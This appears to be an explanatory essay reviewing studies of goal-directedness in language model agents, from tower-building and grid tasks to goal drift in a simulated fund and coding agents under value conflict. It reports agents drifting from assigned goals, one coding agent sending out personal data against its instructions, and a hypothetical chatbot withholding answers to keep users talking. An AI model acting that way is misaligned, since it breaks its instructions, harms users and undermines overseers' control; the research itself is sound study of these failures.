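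Long conversations alone don't confirm the suspicion that a chatbot is trying to keep people talking, since people may also stay because the answers are good. Better evidence comes from cases where a good answer would end the conversation, such as when a borrower only wants to know when the library closes. If the chatbot withholds the closing time and asks which branch he likes best, it has prioritized keeping him in the conversation over answering his question.

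Even this could be a habit, because training may have taught the chatbot to ask a question whenever a conversation seems about to end. To test this, the librarian can add a note to the hidden instructions that this borrower leaves as soon as anyone asks him a question. A chatbot acting out of habit will probably keep asking questions, while one that aims to keep him there should stop and try something else, perhaps the remark about the thriller.

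## What experiments on language model agents have measured

Researchers have run tests like those the librarian might try on her chatbot, using real models. Most of these studies state a goal in the prompt, such as building a tall tower or making an investment fund profitable, and measure how well the language model agent pursues it. A few newer studies let the model choose a goal, give it none, or check whether it tends to depart from the goal in its instructions.

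### How much of its ability a model uses

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. MEG can't separate these explanations because it depends only on which actions a system takes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

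Their models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%, so a good estimate took several. The researchers scored each model as follows:

1. They asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors.
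2. They simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.
3. They simulated another builder that picks two blocks at random.
4. They compared the model's real towers with those of both simulated builders:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of ability − random)

With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm high on average, and the tallest two-block tower is 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring errors would limit it to 17.4 cm and its towers average 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring allows.

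Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on this task and three others. Most fell short of the full score of 1 on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about each model.

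Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly taller towers when prompted to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its measuring ability allowed.

We can't tell from a low score what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring every block ten times. The model might be making only a weak effort to build the tower, or it might also be trying to be brief. The scores are also out of date, since all eight models have been superseded and the researchers left out reasoning models because those often made up the environment's responses.

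### Whether a wrong move comes from a wrong map

The grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues add evidence from inside the network. GPT-OSS-20B received a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers compared its moves with those on the shortest routes. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on grids seven squares wide and 79% of the time on grids fifteen squares wide. Its accuracy also fell as the researchers added walls.

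They then changed the grids without making them harder, by rotating or mirroring them or by swapping the start and the goal. The agent did about as well as before, so a habit such as always moving right can't explain its success. In every run where a locked door blocked the route, the agent first fetched the key and then reached the goal.

When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. Nothing in the prompt made the key worth having, so this tendency came from the weights. It may be only a habit, though, since nobody tested whether the agent would get around obstacles to reach a useless key.

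Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the agent's activations to find out how it represented the grid. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares, and its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the map decoded from its activations had been accurate. An observer who saw only the moves might conclude that the agent was pursuing the goal carelessly, when it was heading for the wrong square.

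That figure probably overstates how many mistakes a wrong map explains. Two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the decoded map also matched the agent's behaviour slightly less well than the real grid did (83% against 87%).

The activations also contained some information about plans. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a decoder correctly predicted all of its next five moves in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, the decoder was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting long sequences.

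It is less clear whether these internal states steer the agent. When the researchers swapped in activations from a grid with the goal or the agent in another place, the agent's moves changed only if the researchers swapped every layer at once. Editing one layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. Even a state that does steer the agent might be more like a belief than a desire, as with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

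### Keeping to an assigned goal

A longer run gives an agent more chances to lose track of its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this using a simulated investment fund. They explicitly took the intentional stance and made no claims about the agents' internal states. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 rounds of trading, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails that pressed it to do the opposite but never ordered it to change its goal.

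The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They fell sharply when the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal".

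Agents had more trouble switching goals. In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, but it often failed to sell the old ones when it was under pressure after the longest wait. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit.

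The researchers looked for the cause of the drift by changing the agents' histories. Filling the context with one repeated token had little effect on most agents. Replacing an agent's past actions with random strings had a larger effect, and the drift grew with the number of strings. The researchers suggest that agents increasingly copy whatever pattern of behaviour is in their context, but most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

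The high scores hold only for older models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test under pressure with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using an even more explicit prompt. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had them take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B mostly continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

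In a further test, each model continued from its own history of 15 rounds spent maximising profit, but the researchers had rewritten the original instructions to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit unless it could reason first. Claude was probably continuing the behaviour in its history, which supports the objection from instability, although someone who saw only the last ten rounds might think it was strongly attached to profit. How much the history matters also depends on the task. When Menon and colleagues had agents put emergency room patients in order, most recovered from a bad start.

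Researchers have also measured what agents say about their goals. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of a run to state the goal it was following, and agents that had drifted more were more likely to name a goal other than the assigned one. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined the plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on turns when they didn't. But Gemini also mentioned it more often when it was already close to winning, so a strong position may explain part of the difference.

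### Leanings that oppose the prompt

If a model has goals of its own, they may show where it departs from its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. They put comments in the code that argued for breaking the rule. In a matching experiment, they reversed both the rule and the comments. If agents only gave in to pressure, they should break both rules about equally often.

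When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments were in favour of security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often over twelve requests, and in every run by the ninth. With the two values swapped, it mostly complied. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar tendency to favour privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite tendency and sent out personal data against its instructions.

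This comes closer than the drift scores to showing something that a model brings to the task, because the prompt pushed against it. But comments about a security breach may be more persuasive than comments about slow code. GPT-5 mini also almost never broke the rule against anonymising data until the comments urged it to. So its leaning towards privacy affected which arguments swayed it, but there is little sign that it tried to protect privacy when nobody raised the subject.

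### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

An agent that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether models' failures look like the pursuit of some other goal or like accidents. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

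Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". Suppose a borrower owes $3. A chatbot that always says $1 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A chatbot that says $1 half the time and $5 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is right, so its error-incoherence is 1.

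Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a question needed and the number of actions a programming task took. When a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on a particular question, its mistakes were also less consistent, although it was right about as often.

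The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, the mistakes of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were about as consistent or slightly less so, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a function step by step. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

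Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He adds that error-incoherence measures how much of a model's error is random, not how much error there is. A model that almost never fails can therefore have high error-incoherence because its few failures are random, and still be very good at pursuing a goal. A reply on the authors' behalf accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment.

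The finding about length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a model might reason for longer because it is already unsure, in which case the uncertainty would explain both the length and the scattered answers.

Consistent errors also don't have to come from a goal, since a mistaken belief can produce them. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, argues that a deceptive system would show up as bias because it would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome. This holds if the researchers measure the outcome the system is aiming at. A library chatbot that wanted to keep borrowers talking might mention a thriller in one conversation and ask about their favourite branch in the next. Its replies would look scattered if researchers scored them against the correct answer, even though they were all meant to prolong the conversation.

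### Letting models choose

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) measured which goals people and language models chose in a game. In each round, the player picks one of six potions and tries to brew it by guessing the order of the ingredients. Easy potions need two ingredients and hard ones four, and some recipes contain clues to others. After 144 rounds of free choice, the player takes a surprise test on all the recipes. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments.

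People tended to explore the potions, learn the recipes gradually and then practise them in turn. They brewed their chosen potion in 40% of rounds and got 64% right on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they kept repeating a recipe once they had found one that worked. These two models and Claude also chose easy potions more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human choices, but its runs varied less than people's did. Asking models to reason step by step or to act as human participants changed little. A later check with GPT-5.4 on the same on-screen version that people played supported the same conclusion.

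These are stable preferences among goals, and the prompt didn't specify them, though it did supply the six options and require a choice. Several models favoured whichever potion was listed first, which looks more like a habit of picking the first item than like wanting that potion.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put ten models into simulated workplaces, such as a city office planning its budget, without giving them a task. The files contained real problems to solve, and the prompts said things like "Do what you want." The files changed only if the agent changed them, so no new event could prompt it to act. The agent read the records in 97% of these runs but produced a document or set itself a task in only 19%. In 80%, it wrote nothing and mostly read and reread files until it ran out of turns or time. When the prompt asked for a short summary, the agent produced something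 in 86% of runs.

This is the most direct test so far of whether agents come up with goals that nobody assigned, and most of these models did not. An earlier study, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), found more activity. Its agents ran in a continuous loop with a lasting memory and built projects, investigated themselves or wrote philosophy. The study attributes this to training data and model design rather than to self-awareness.

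Inactivity doesn't prove that a model has no goal. In a third of Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, as we would expect of a system that aims to do what people ask. Most of the ten models were also small or old, so their results may be a poor guide to stronger models. When the researchers told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5, added for this test, worked on one of the real problems in 87% of runs, compared with 3% for the other nine models.

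### From agents to a model that only chats

All of these agents acted over many steps, so the results may not apply to a chatbot, even one with the same weights. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* by giving a model the same goal in two formats, each involving a conversation with a simulated person. In the ordinary chat format, the person's words arrived as user messages. In the tool format, the model spoke by calling a tool, received the person's replies as tool results, and kept its earlier reasoning.

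| Result | Qwen3.8-Flash, chat | Qwen3.8-Flash, tool format | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, chat | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, tool format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation it secured, out of $2 | $0.68 | $0.76 | $0.67 | $0.69 |
| Purchases at or below its target price | 13% | 29% | 7% | 16% |

In the chat columns, the models could reason before each message but didn't see their reasoning from earlier turns. This explains at most part of the gap between the formats, because Qwen still did better in the tool format than in a chat where it kept its reasoning. Developers train models to pursue goals through tools, so the tool format may prompt them to keep pursuing one. Whatever the cause, scores from agent experiments probably overstate how well the same model would pursue a goal in a chat.

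The methods of these experiments apply to single-purpose models better than the numerical results do. For example, the librarian can use Everitt and colleagues' formula to check whether her chatbot uses its knowledge of the rules on fines. Suppose it picks the right reply 95% of the time when she asks about the rules, but only 60% of the time when a borrower asks what he owes. Choosing at random among four replies would be right 25% of the time, so the chatbot scores (60 − 25)/(95 − 25) = 0.5 for answering borrowers correctly. Lack of knowledge of the rules doesn't explain the shortfall, but trouble applying them to a borrower's case might.

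That score still concerns a goal the library assigned. To look for one it didn't assign, the librarian could adapt the experiment on coding agents. She would write one set of instructions that puts accuracy ahead of pleasing borrowers and another that reverses the order. Then she would have test users argue against whichever set the chatbot was given, about equally persuasively each time. If the chatbot soon stops putting accuracy first when told to, but keeps putting borrowers' approval first when told to do that, the difference comes from something other than its instructions.
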